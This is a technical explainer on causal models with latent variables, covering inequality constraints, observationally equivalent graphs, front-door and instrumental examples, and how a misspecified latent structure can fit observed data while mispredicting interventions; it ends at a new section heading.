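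Q(V2 = V4 | 0, 0) + Q(V2 = V4 | 0, 1) + Q(V2 = V4 | 1, 0) + Q(V2 ≠ V4 | 1, 1) ≤ 3

Here Q is the district factor of V2 and V4, and the numbers after the bar are the values of V1 and V3. The other seven inequalities come from choosing a different setting as the exception or swapping "equal" and "unequal" throughout.

These inequalities can rule out data that satisfy every equation the graph implies. In an example adapted from Sachs and colleagues, V1, V2 and V3 are independent fair coin flips. V4 equals V2 with probability 7/8, unless V1 and V3 are both 1, in which case it differs from V2 with probability 7/8. V1 and V3 are independent given V2, and the Verma constraint holds because the reweighted probability of V4 = 1 is always one half. But the four terms add up to 3.5, so this chain cannot produce the data if U acts only on V2 and V4.

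Inequalities can also distinguish graphs that imply exactly the same equations. For example, adding either V1 → V4 or V2 → V4 to the chain with U on V2 and V4 gives a graph whose only equations come from the independence of V1 and V3 given V2. Adding V2 → V4 creates an instrumental pattern, with V1 as the instrument, and eight nontrivial inequalities, whereas adding V1 → V4 leaves no inequalities.

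Inequality constraints are common. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, fix the causal order of the observed variables and group graphs that can produce the same distributions. Inequality constraints appear in 5 of the 15 groups with three observed variables and in at least 85% of the groups with four.

Evans proves that a graph with several latent variables in a district always constrains discrete data if two observed variables have no arrow between them and no latent cause in common. Some graphs that do not meet this condition also exclude certain distributions.

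### Three variables that always agree

Suppose three binary variables A, B and C are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half. If none of them affects another, one latent variable can explain the data by acting as a coin flip that all three copy. More generally, *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) notes that one latent cause of all the observed variables can produce any distribution.

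The triangle graph instead has three independent latent variables, U_AB, U_AC and U_BC, one for each pair. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (Steudel and Ay, 2010) proved that this graph cannot produce these data. *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz, 2016) gives a short proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that the triangle does produce the data.

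1. Create a new variable A′ that works exactly like A but uses a fresh, independent copy of U_AB. It still uses the original U_AC.
2. C does not depend on U_AB, so A′ and C have the same joint distribution as A and C. A′ therefore always equals C.
3. B also always equals C, so A′ always equals B.
4. But A′ and B no longer have any cause in common, so they are independent, and two independent fair coins agree only half the time.

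The same construction gives an inequality. Code the values as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. For any three such values, A′C + BC ≤ 1 + A′B. Taking averages, and using the independence of A′ and B, gives

E[AC] + E[BC] ≤ 1 + E[A] · E[B]

When the variables always agree and each is equally often −1 and +1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

The triangle can be ruled out even when the three variables do not always agree. Wolfe and colleagues consider data in which all three agree with probability α and the six other outcomes are equally likely. The inequality rules out the triangle when α is above 62.5%, and a construction with more copies lowers this threshold to about 59.8%. They also find explicit triangle models for every α up to 50%, but could not determine whether the triangle is possible between 50% and about 59.8%.

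Steudel and Ay's proof uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. *Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2012) illustrates their condition with the question of whether three languages have a common ancestor. All three variables must share a cause if

H(A) + H(B) + H(C) > 2 · H(A, B, C)

For variables that always agree, the left side is three bits and the right side is two. The condition detects redundancy, meaning the same information in all three variables, but not every kind of dependence. For example, suppose A, B and C take the values −1 and +1, and their product is always 1. Any two of them determine the third, but pairwise causes can still produce this dependence. They do so when each latent variable is a fair coin with values −1 and +1, and each observed variable is the product of its two latent causes.

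The entropy condition can also miss distributions that the triangle excludes. Suppose exactly one of the three variables is 1 and the others are 0, with each variable equally likely to be 1. The left side is then about 2.75 bits and the right side about 3.17, so the condition holds. Wolfe and colleagues rule out the triangle here by adding copies A₂, B₂ and C₂. Because the copies share no causes with one another and each equals 1 a third of the time, all three sometimes equal 1 together. The copies are connected to the original variables so that A₂ = 1 implies C = 0, B₂ = 1 implies A = 0, and C₂ = 1 implies B = 0, since no two variables are ever both 1 in the original data. A, B and C would then sometimes all be 0, which never happens.

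None of these arguments shows that the common cause is latent. If A affects B and C directly, A itself is the common cause. Steudel and Ay note that one can infer a latent cause only by ruling out such effects, for example because all three variables were measured at the same time.

### Replacing a shared latent variable with pairwise ones

Many learned models allow only pairwise latent variables. *A Full DAG Score-Based Algorithm for Learning Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) searches for latent confounders with two children each, and *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning* (2023) trains neural networks on graphs that represent confounding by double-headed edges between two variables. Evans traces the idea that latent variables never need more than two children back to an early paper by Pearl and Verma. He points out that the idea is correct for conditional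 independences but too restrictive in general.

Double-headed edges are harmless if a model uses only the equations they imply, as the nested Markov model does, because shared and pairwise latent variables imply the same equations and differ only in their inequalities. But an algorithm that creates a separate latent variable for each edge also imposes the inequalities of the pairwise graph. Replacing a shared latent variable with pairwise ones can shrink the marginal model but never enlarge it, because a shared variable with several components can always reproduce the effects of the pairwise ones.

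Replacing one latent cause shared by A, B and C with a separate one for each pair may shrink the set of distributions the model allows, depending on the arrows among the three variables. Without any arrows, the pairwise model excludes data in which A, B and C vary but always agree. With the arrows A → B and A → C, both models are saturated, meaning they allow every joint distribution, because A can have any distribution and, for each value of A, the latent variable shared by B and C can give them any joint distribution.

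An alternative is to let one edge join any number of variables. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Graphical Models with Multidirected Edges* (2020) learns such graphs from data, assuming that effects are linear, the noise is not Gaussian, and variables that share a latent cause do not directly affect each other.

Replacing a shared latent variable with one for each pair of its children does not change which causal effects are identifiable, as long as the arrows stay the same. The same variables remain connected through latent causes, so the districts do not change. The ID algorithm combines district factors, so it returns the same formula for both graphs.

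Experiments may not reveal the difference either. When an intervention sets one of three variables that share a latent cause, that cause can influence only the other two, just like a pairwise latent variable. Evans gives two saturated graphs that differ only in whether they have one shared latent cause or several pairwise ones, and shows that they become identical after an intervention on any observed variable.

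Allowing only pairwise latent variables can still lead to wrong causal conclusions if the algorithm also has to learn the arrows between observed variables. Suppose one latent coin flip determines A, B and C, and none of them affects another. The pairwise model cannot fit these data without such arrows, but it fits perfectly with the single arrow A → B, because a latent variable can make A and C agree while B copies A. An algorithm that selects this model would wrongly predict that setting A changes B.

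## Latent structures that observed data cannot tell apart

Two causal graphs can imply the same equations and inequalities but different effects for the same intervention. Ansanelli and colleagues call two graphs observationally equivalent if they have the same marginal model, regardless of how many values the observed variables can take. One graph observationally dominates another if its marginal model contains the other's. The dominance is strict if the larger model contains distributions that the smaller one excludes. Some pairs of graphs are incomparable because each graph can produce distributions that the other cannot.

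### An effect or a shared cause

The simplest case has two observed variables. Suppose half of all patients take a drug (X = 1), and 80% of them recover (Y = 1), compared with 30% of the other patients. The graph X → Y reproduces these figures with the product P(x) · P(y | x). The graph X ← U → Y, which has no arrow between X and Y, reproduces them with a latent variable U that determines both X and Y. Both graphs are saturated, meaning that they can fit any joint distribution of X and Y.

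The two graphs imply different effects of the drug. If X → Y is correct, 80% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and 30% if nobody did. If X ← U → Y is correct, 55% would recover either way. A third graph, which has both the arrow and the latent variable, is also saturated. It allows any recovery rate from 40% to 90% if everyone takes the drug, because 40% of all patients took it and recovered, 10% took it and did not recover, and the data don't show how the other half would have responded to it.

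An experiment on X could settle the question, but more observed data would not. Evans proves that if two graphs have different arrows among the observed variables, some intervention can distinguish them. If only one graph has the arrow A → B, researchers can set every observed variable except B and check whether B still depends on A.

Assumptions about the latent variable can also break the equivalence, for instance if U is assumed to have too few values to produce every joint distribution of X and Y. *Causal Inference via Algebraic Geometry* (Lee and Spekkens, 2017) studies such restrictions for two binary variables, limiting the number of latent variables, the number of values each can take, or the functions through which they act. Any conclusion about the arrow then depends on an assumption about an unmeasured variable.

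### Two rules that preserve the marginal model

In larger graphs, it is rarely obvious whether two latent structures are equivalent. Henson, Lal and Pusey proved a useful rule in 2014. Adding an arrow A → B leaves the marginal model unchanged if A and B share a latent parent and every parent of A, observed or latent, is also a parent of B. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The value of A depends only on its parents and its own noise.
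2. The shared latent parent can absorb this noise as an additional component.
3. The parents of B now include everything that determines A, so the function for B can compute A without an arrow from it.

The rule also works in reverse, to remove an arrow.

Another rule splits a latent variable. Suppose U influences two separate groups of observed variables, C and D. Two independent latent variables, one for each group, can replace U under these conditions:

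- Every variable in D has all the variables in C, and all their observed parents, among its own parents.
- Any other latent variable that influences C either influences nothing outside C or influences all of D.

The arrows from C to D can restore the dependence between the groups that splitting U seems to remove. Given any values of C and its parents, U has some conditional distribution. Because the variables in D can depend on those values, they can use random numbers from the new latent variable for D to generate a substitute for U with this distribution. Evans proved an early version of the rule, and Ansanelli and colleagues extended it to more graphs, including some where several latent variables must be split at once.

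Together, the rules show that observed data cannot distinguish the three graphs for X and Y. In X ← U → Y, X's only parent, U, is also a parent of Y, so adding X → Y does not change which observed distributions the graph allows. U can then be split into one part for X and another for Y. Each part has a single child and acts only as noise, so both can be dropped, which leaves X → Y.

Sachs and colleagues apply the rules to a graph with three observed variables, Z, X and Y. The latent variable U1 influences Z and X, the latent variable U2 influences X and Y, and the only arrow between observed variables is X → Y.

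1. The only parent of Z is U1, which is also a parent of X. Adding Z → X therefore gives an equivalent graph.
2. In this new graph, X has Z as a parent, Z has no observed parents, and U2 does not influence Z. U1 can therefore be split into one part for Z and another for X.
3. Each part has only one child and can be dropped. The result is the instrumental-variable graph, Z → X → Y with U2 as a latent confounder of X and Y.

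All three graphs therefore imply the same instrumental inequalities, and no observed data can show whether Z causes X, shares a latent cause with it, or both. This ambiguity is harmless for estimating the effect of X on Y. The transformations change only how Z and X arise, and leave U2 and the function for Y alone, so the three graphs allow the same values of P(Y | do(X)). But the ambiguity matters for interventions on Z, which can affect X and Y in the other two graphs but not in the original.

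The rules apply only when their conditions hold. Adding X → Z to the original graph, instead of Z → X, enlarges the marginal model because U2 is a parent of X but not of Z. An example adapted from Ansanelli and colleagues shows this. Let U1 and U2 be fair coin flips, and let X = 1 if they differ. When X = 0, Z copies U1 and Y copies U2. When X = 1, both Z and Y are 0. All records with Z = 1 then have X = 0 and Y = 1, while a third of those with Z = 0 have X = 0 and Y = 0. These proportions add up to 4/3, but the instrumental inequality limits their sum to 1.

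The rules also explain why the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4, with a latent confounder U of V2 and V4, loses all its inequality constraints when the edge V1 → V4 is added. With that edge, both parents of V2 (V1 and U) are also parents of V4, so one can add V2 → V4 and then split and remove U. The resulting graph has no latent variables, so it implies only conditional independences. For discrete data, Evans (2023) proved that a graph implies no inequality constraints only if it is equivalent to some graph without latent variables. Sachs and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether the existing rules can always find such a graph.

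### How many structures data can distinguish

The classification by Ansanelli and colleagues covers all latent structures with up to four observed variables. It fixes the causal order, which excludes the familiar ambiguity between X → Y and Y → X. With the order fixed, two different graphs are never equivalent if neither has latent variables, or if neither has arrows between observed variables. The remaining ambiguity arises when either a latent variable or an arrow can explain the same dependence.

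| | Two observed variables | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 4 | 72 | 7,296 |
| Equivalence classes | 2 | 15 | 1,253 to 1,444 |
| Classes with inequality constraints | 0 | 5 | At least 85% |
| Classes that conditional independences alone can single out | 2 | 9 | 114 |

The rules merge graphs into groups, which gives an upper limit on the number of classes. With three observed variables, the edge-adding rule reduces 72 graphs to 44 groups, and splitting latent variables reduces these to 15. A lower limit comes from finding distributions that one graph can produce and another cannot. The most powerful method used for this determines which combinations of values can have non-zero probability while all others have probability zero. The two limits are equal with three variables, but with four, up to 191 possible classes remain unresolved.

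Conditional independences can single out nine of the three-variable classes, not 10 as the paper reports. The other six classes in the paper's list, the saturated class and the five with inequality constraints, imply no conditional independences, so an algorithm that tests only conditional independences cannot tell them apart. With four variables, such an algorithm can single out fewer than 10% of the classes. Using Verma constraints and inequalities as well would therefore distinguish many more structures.

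Even complete knowledge of the observed distribution would not distinguish many causal graphs from one another. At least 2,134 of the 7,296 four-variable graphs, about 29%, are saturated and therefore equivalent. Known methods cannot determine whether three more are saturated.

### Using the order to choose a model

Dominance reduces the number of structures that researchers have to check, because a graph can produce every distribution that the graphs it dominates can produce. If a graph cannot produce the observed distribution, researchers can also rule out every graph it dominates.

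The same reasoning applies to finite samples. Ansanelli and colleagues suggest fitting each structure to one part of the data and measuring its prediction error on the rest. If a structure's error is large on both parts, it underfits, and so does every structure it dominates. If a structure overfits compared with one it dominates, so does every structure that dominates the overfitting one.

However, a more flexible structure does not always overfit. Suppose the true graph implies that A and B are independent. In a finite sample they will almost always be slightly correlated, and a graph without this constraint can fit that accidental correlation. By contrast, an extra inequality constraint matters only if the true distribution is close to the limit it sets. Otherwise the sample will usually satisfy the inequality anyway, and the structures with and without it will predict new data about equally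 well.

*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance to find the causes of failures in systems such as cloud applications. The method compares data from normal operation with data from a failure to find which variables' mechanisms have changed. A binary variable F marks the two periods and has an arrow to each variable whose mechanism changed. If a change in X alone can explain the data, so can changes in both X and Y, because the graph with both changes has the same arrows plus F → Y. The method reports the smallest sets of changes that fit.

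Suppose X affects Y and they also share a latent cause. A change in the mechanism of X can then alter P(y | x) even if the mechanism of Y stays the same, so a test that compares P(y | x) across the two periods can wrongly indicate that the mechanism of Y changed. But if only the mechanism of X changed, the period indicator F is a valid instrument for the effect of X on Y. Data that violate the instrumental inequalities therefore prove that the mechanism of Y changed as well.

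Rahman and colleagues train neural causal models instead of deriving constraints for each graph. They check whether the models can reproduce both datasets while one variable's mechanism stays fixed. In two simulated settings with latent confounding, the method identified exactly the right set of changed mechanisms 79% and 81% of the time. It can still miss a real change because it chooses the smallest set that explains the data. If the mechanisms of both X and Y changed, but a change in X alone could have produced the same data, the method may report only X.

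### The case for the more constrained structure

When two structures both fit and one strictly dominates the other, researchers usually prefer the one with the smaller marginal model. Ansanelli and colleagues cite Pearl's argument that this structure is more falsifiable. It rules out more possible data, so a good fit is more impressive.

This argument is most convincing when the smaller model implies an extra equation. If only the larger model were correct, its parameters would have to take special values for the data to satisfy that equation exactly. Faithfulness, the assumption that influences do not cancel exactly, reflects the same preference. An extra inequality supports the smaller model less strongly, because the larger model may satisfy it for a wide range of parameter values.

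Equivalent structures rule out exactly the same data, so falsifiability cannot help to choose between them. Evans therefore recommends that a search algorithm report the whole equivalence class instead of a single graph. For the drug with an 80% recovery rate among its users, the algorithm would report both the graph in which the drug works and the one in which it does nothing.

Even when the preference selects one structure, the resulting causal estimate can be wrong. Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to take a drug or not. The drug has no effect, but nurses visit the patients assigned to it more often, which helps some of them recover. Of the patients, 90% follow their assignment, and among these, 60% recover if assigned to the drug and 40% if not. Another 5% always take the drug and always recover, and the remaining 5% never take it and never recover.

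These data satisfy all four instrumental inequalities, so the instrumental-variable graph fits perfectly. Adding an arrow from assignment to recovery to represent the nurses' visits makes the graph saturated, meaning it can fit any distribution of the observed variables. The preference for falsifiable models therefore favours the graph without this arrow.

Under that graph, the more falsifiable one, the data imply that the drug raises the recovery rate by at least 18 percentage points, although its true effect is zero. Among patients assigned to the drug, 59% take it and recover, so at least 59% of all patients would recover if everyone took it. Among the others, 59% go without the drug and do not recover, so at most 41% of all patients would recover if nobody took it.

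## Why a wrong latent structure can fit well and mispredict interventions

In the trial with the nurses' visits, the preferred model reproduced every observed probability but still gave a useless drug a benefit of at least 18 percentage points. This can happen in three ways. First, the wrong structure and the right one may both be able to produce the observed distribution, as they always can if they are observationally equivalent. Second, the effect may not be identifiable even in the right graph. Third, the wrong structure may imply a constraint that the true distribution violates so slightly that the fit is barely worse.

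### Equivalent structures

Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, use smoking (A), hypertension (M) and heart disease (Y) as their running example. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have hypertension. The invented rates of heart disease are:

| | No hypertension | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
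| Non-smokers | 20% | 30% |
| Smokers | 60% | 70% |

One candidate is the complete graph, with the arrows A → M, A → Y and M → Y and no latent variable. Nothing confounds smoking in this graph, so the effect of setting A follows from the conditional probabilities:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22

Smoking therefore raises the rate of heart disease by 46 percentage points.

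The other candidate is the front-door graph, A → M → Y, with a latent variable U that influences A and Y. It has no arrow from A to Y, so smoking can cause heart disease only through hypertension. Nothing confounds A and M, and conditioning on A blocks the only confounding path between M and Y. Combining these two steps gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) · Σ_a′ P(a′) · P(y | a′, m)

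The inner sum is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5 with hypertension and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 without it. The rest is the same kind of average as before:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42

The effect is now only 6 points. If everyone stopped smoking, the share of the population with heart disease would fall from 45% to 22% under the complete graph, but only to 42% under the front-door graph.

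We cannot tell from the data which graph is right. The complete graph has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 free parameters, enough to represent any distribution of three binary variables. The front-door graph gives every possible record the same probability as the fitted complete graph if U is a fair coin, A copies U, and Y depends on M and U with the probabilities in the table, reading "U = 1" for "smokers". With unlimited data, both therefore reach the same maximum average log-likelihood, about −1.766 nats per record (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

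A penalized score does not solve the problem. With a binary U, the front-door model has nine parameters: one for U, two each for A and M, and four for Y. BIC penalizes all nine, so the complete graph scores better, but it would score better even if the front-door graph had generated the data.

In both graphs, smoking raises the rate of hypertension by 60 points and hypertension raises the rate of heart disease by 10, so multiplying the two gives the 6 points that pass through hypertension. The graphs disagree about the remaining 40 points, the gap between smokers and non-smokers with the same blood pressure, which the complete graph attributes to smoking and the front-door graph to U. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, point out that when smoking also acts directly, the front-door formula still measures an indirect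 effect through the mediator, under a different independence assumption. An analyst who wrongly chose the front-door graph here would get the effect through hypertension right but mistake it for the total effect of smoking.

Equivalent graphs can mispredict interventions even without a latent variable. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a person is sick on half of all days, and sees a doctor the next day with probability 80% if sick and 20% if not. An arrow from sickness to the visit and an arrow from the visit to sickness fit these data equally well. If someone pays the person $100 to see the doctor, the correct graph still predicts a 50% chance of sickness, while the reversed graph predicts 80%.

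### The right graph, but no unique effect

Suppose a researcher allows for both explanations of the 40 points by including both the arrow A → Y and the latent confounder U in the smoking graph. This graph contains both of the earlier ones, so it is right if either of them is. But under this graph, the data no longer determine the effect of smoking.

The records have the same gap as those for the drug with the 80% recovery rate, because they don't show how today's non-smokers would fare if they smoked, or how smokers would fare if they didn't. The rate of heart disease could be anywhere from 34% to 84% if everyone smoked, and from 11% to 61% if nobody did. The effect of smoking can therefore be anything from −27 to +73 percentage points, and a model with any effect in this range can fit the records perfectly. A learned model with this graph will still return a single number, which depends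 on the starting point of the optimization, a prior, or the assumed form of U.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Generative Modeling for Confounding Robust Treatment Evaluation*, give a continuous example in which the error is easy to see. A latent variable U with a standard normal distribution determines both an action and its reward:

X = −U/2 and Y = −X² + U²

In the observed data, U always equals −2X, so every record satisfies Y = 3X², and larger actions in either direction seem to bring larger rewards. If an intervention sets X to x, U no longer changes with X, and the average reward is 1 − x². At x = 2, the observed reward is 12, but the average reward under intervention is −3.

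Zhang and Bareinboim fitted a flexible regression (a Gaussian process) to samples from this system. It matched the observed relationship perfectly but failed to predict the effect of interventions. They also describe a second system that produces the same data, but its reward is Y = ¾U², so the action has no effect on it. U influences X and Y in both systems, so knowing the latent structure would not be enough to tell them apart without knowledge of the functions or data from an experiment.

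### A weakly violated constraint

In the two cases so far the misfit is exactly zero. It can also be positive but tiny. Let Z be how strongly a doctor encourages a patient to exercise, X how much the patient exercises, and Y the patient's fitness. All three are Gaussian with mean zero, and

X = 0.1 · Z + e_X

Y = 0.5 · X + e_Y

The variables Z and X and the error e_Y each have a variance of 1. Unmeasured motivation raises both exercise and fitness, so the covariance of X and e_Y is 0.3. Encouragement is a valid but weak instrument, because it explains only 1% of the variance of exercise.

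A modeller who leaves out motivation fits the plain chain Z → X → Y and estimates the effect of X on Y as cov(X, Y) / var(X). Since var(X) = 1 and cov(X, Y) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 instead of the true 0.5. A modeller who includes the latent confounder uses Z as an instrument instead, and recovers 0.5 by dividing cov(Z, Y) = 0.05 by cov(Z, X) = 0.1.

The plain chain implies that Z and Y are independent given X. Their covariance given X is in fact

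cov(Z, Y) − cov(Z, X) · cov(X, Y) / var(X) = 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.03

It is negative because exercise is a collider between encouragement and motivation. Among patients who exercise equally, those with more encouragement tend to be less motivated. Given X, the variance of Z is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and that of Y is 1.55 − 0.8² = 0.91. The partial correlation is therefore

ρ = −0.03 / √(0.99 × 0.91) ≈ −0.032

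To turn this into a loss of fit, note that the best-fitting chain has the distribution P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x). Its divergence from the true distribution is the average of log [P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)], which for Gaussian variables equals

−½ · log(1 − ρ²) ≈ 0.0005 nats per observation

A misfit this small is detectable only in a large sample and hardly affects prediction. The chain predicts fitness from exercise with an error variance of 0.91, and adding encouragement as a second predictor lowers that to 0.909. But the chain's estimate of the effect of exercise is 60% too large. If an experiment randomized exercise while keeping its variance at one, the chain's predictions would diverge from the results by about 0.052 nats, roughly 100 times the misfit in the observed data.

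Nothing about the bias depends on how strong the instrument is. If the coefficient of Z → X is π and the covariance between X and e_Y is c, the bias is c, the covariance of Z and Y given X is −πc, and the misfit is approximately

½ · π²c² / [(1 − π²)(1 − c²)]

With c = 0.3, this gives:

| Coefficient of Z → X | Bias in the effect of X on Y | Partial correlation of Z and Y given X | Misfit per observation (nats) |
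|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.032 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | −0.003 | 0.000005 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the instrument does nothing. The chain fits perfectly, and the true graph no longer identifies the effect.

### Why the misfit shrinks faster than the bias

The quadratic relationship holds beyond this example. Suppose a wrong model implies that some quantity is zero when its true value is δ. The divergence between the truth and the best-fitting version of the model is never negative and is zero when δ is zero, so it has a minimum there. If the divergence changes smoothly with δ, its slope at that minimum is zero, and its leading term is proportional to δ². Dividing δ by ten therefore divides the divergence by about a hundred.

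No such rule ties the bias to δ. In the exercise example, δ is −πc, and the bias is the size of the violation divided by π. A violation of −0.03 could come from a strong instrument and slight confounding or from a weak instrument and heavy confounding. A good fit therefore limits the bias only if something else guarantees that the instrument isn't too weak.

Some pairs of models are even harder to tell apart. *Model selection and local geometry* (Evans, 2018) compares Gaussian models in which X and Y are independent, such as the collider X → Z ← Y, with models in which they are independent given Z, such as the chain X → Z → Y. The collider requires the correlation of X and Y to be zero, and the chain requires it to equal the product of their correlations with Z. When those two correlations are small, their product is much smaller, and the misfit is proportional to the square of the product.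 Halving both correlations divides the misfit by 16, so researchers need 16 times as many records to distinguish the models. Yet setting Z changes Y in the chain but not in the collider.

This limits which statistical guarantees are possible. An estimation method is pointwise consistent if its error vanishes in any given system as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size keeps the error small in every system under consideration. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, recalls that some algorithms are pointwise consistent under faithfulness, but that uniform consistency is impossible when latent confounders may be present. The table suggests why, since for any sample size, some value of π is small enough to hide the confounding while the bias stays at 0.3.

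Zhang restores uniform consistency for linear models with an unknown time order by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. The stronger version roughly requires every dependence to be either zero or not very close to zero. In the exercise example, this excludes the problematic case by assumption.

Repeating a study does not help much either, since a second study of exercise would find 0.8 again. In *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, Vowels (2021) simulated 5,000 records and regressed an outcome on one of its causes while ignoring a confounder. The estimated effect was 1.28, but the true effect was 2. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Vowels warns that successful replications can reinforce such wrong conclusions.

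### Predictions that survive a wrong graph

A wrong graph can still make correct predictions. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, count how many effects of one variable on another a graph gets wrong when there are no latent variables. In a graph with five variables, and so 20 such effects, adding a false arrow caused no errors, whereas reversing an arrow caused eight, the most that a single wrong edge can cause. They prove that a graph gets every effect right, for all distributions that the true graph allows, exactly when it contains all the true graph's arrows. With enough data, the estimated influence along an extra arrow is zero.

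In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) state the stricter requirement that the graph must be identical to the true one. This requirement is correct among graphs that imply the same independences, but Peters and Bühlmann's theorem shows that it is too strict in general.

Superfluous parts do more harm when the graph has latent variables, because they can make an effect unidentifiable. The answer then becomes less precise but stays correct. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) tests this with two instruments and a latent confounder of X and Y. Under the correct graph, the range for the effect was 0.01 to 0.41. A false arrow from one instrument to Y widened the range to between −0.23 and 0.59, and false arrows from both widened it to between −0.35 and 0.67. Both wider ranges contain the correct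 one. Omitting an arrow or a latent variable is more dangerous, because it can produce a narrow range that excludes the truth, as in the trial with the nurses' visits.

When a model does omit a latent confounder, the damage depends on the confounder's position. Sullivan and VanderWeele (2021), in *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models*, work this out for a cause A, a mediator M and an outcome Y in linear models:

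| Omitted confounder acts on | Total effect of A on Y | Direct effect | Indirect effect through M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and M | Biased | Unbiased | Biased |
| A and Y | Biased | Biased | Unbiased |
| M and Y | Unbiased | Biased | Biased |

In the smoking example, as in the middle row, the two graphs imply different total effects but the same 6-point effect through hypertension.

Sullivan and VanderWeele also simulated the last row, with 20,000 records and a measured variable C that influences A and M but not Y. All the other effects were 0.6. The model that omitted the latent confounder estimated the effect of M on Y as 0.87, the direct effect of A on Y as 0.44, and the effect of C on Y as −0.17 instead of zero. The errors nearly cancel in the total effect of A, which comes to about 0.94, while the true value is 0.96.

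This cancellation depends on the false arrow from C to Y. When Sullivan and VanderWeele removed it, the estimated direct effect fell to 0.40, and the total effect implied by their estimates fell to about 0.88. So correcting one part of a misspecified graph can make a causal estimate worse.

A wrong graph can still correctly predict how setting one variable affects particular outcomes. Ambuehl and colleagues report a condition for this that the economist Ran Spiegler proved. In the assumed graph, or one that implies the same independences, the action and the outcomes of interest must all be directly connected to one another, and no other variable may cause any of them. The person must also act without first observing other variables. The fitted model then reproduces the joint distribution of the action and outcomes, which is enough to predict the action's effects as long as nothing confounds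 the action.

In the exercise example, the chain without motivation meets this condition for the effect of encouragement on exercise, which it correctly estimates as 0.1, but not for the effect of encouragement on fitness, which it estimates as 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 instead of 0.05.

Their survey also shows how large such errors can get. Suppose salt consumption and longevity are uncorrelated, but researchers use the chain salt → blood pressure → longevity. With Gaussian variables, the chain can imply a correlation of up to 0.5 between salt consumption and longevity. Researchers with data on all three variables would notice an error that large immediately. But longevity is hard to observe, so studies often stop at blood pressure, and then no dataset includes both salt consumption and longevity, which are needed to detect the error.

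A researcher can also avoid choosing a single graph. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes causal effects from a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences among the observed variables. The effects it computes do not depend on which graph in the class is correct. In the smoking example, the algorithm can determine very little about causal effects, because no conditional independence holds among the three variables to narrow down the class.

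### Latent variables in new situations

The front-door model of smoking contains a variable U that equals 1 for every smoker and 0 for everyone else. An analyst might call it "genetic predisposition" and report that all smokers have it. If the complete graph is correct, no such predisposition exists, and U duplicates the smoking variable.

*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives a general argument against trusting latent variables inferred from a fitted model. Steinhardt is interested in learning people's preferences, which are latent, from their behaviour. The usual procedure chooses the parameters that best predict the observed choices, then uses the fitted model to infer the preferences. If the model is misspecified, the inferred variable is whatever helps prediction, which need not be people's actual preferences even if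 it is labelled that way.

Steinhardt describes a model that infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The model may attribute the effect of temperature to another variable that happened to be correlated with it. The estimates of people's preferences may also become less certain, or make preferences for different drinks look more alike than they are. Any of these changes can improve predictions for similar days, but the predictions may be wrong when prices or the weather change. The same problem matters more for timber auctions, where officials want to infer what bidders value to predict how they would bid under different rules.

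Unlike overfitting, this problem can't be fixed with more data. Steinhardt compares it to fitting a straight line to part of a parabola, where the best line depends on which part the data cover, even with unlimited data. The plain chain for exercise has the same problem. Suppose a new programme doubles the variance of exercise for reasons unrelated to motivation. The slope of fitness on exercise then falls from 0.8 to (0.5 × 2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65, though exercise affects the body as before.

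Acting on a model can change the correlations it was learned from. Ambuehl and colleagues describe Spiegler's example of a person who mistakes a harmless symptom for the cause of a disease and can take a supplement that masks the symptom. While she doesn't take the supplement, symptom and disease are strongly correlated, so she concludes that it would help and starts taking it. Once she takes it all the time, the correlation disappears and she concludes that it is useless. Her estimates keep changing with her behaviour, and she settles into taking the supplement some of the time.

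Steinhardt states that a well-specified model would recover the latent variable, given enough data and some technical conditions. This claim depends heavily on those conditions, because he calls a model well-specified if some choice of parameters reproduces the true distribution of the observed data, and both models of smoking meet that definition. A reader's comment on the essay attributes the problem to the data, which may be plentiful but not rich enough to determine the latent variables.

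His proposed remedy, which fits either diagnosis, is to judge a model by its predictions across many situations, including those that interventions create, and not only the one that produced the training data. He concedes that it is less clear how to train a model this way, since data from the other situations usually do not exist.

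## How causal models with latent variables are trained, and what happens when the latent part is wrong

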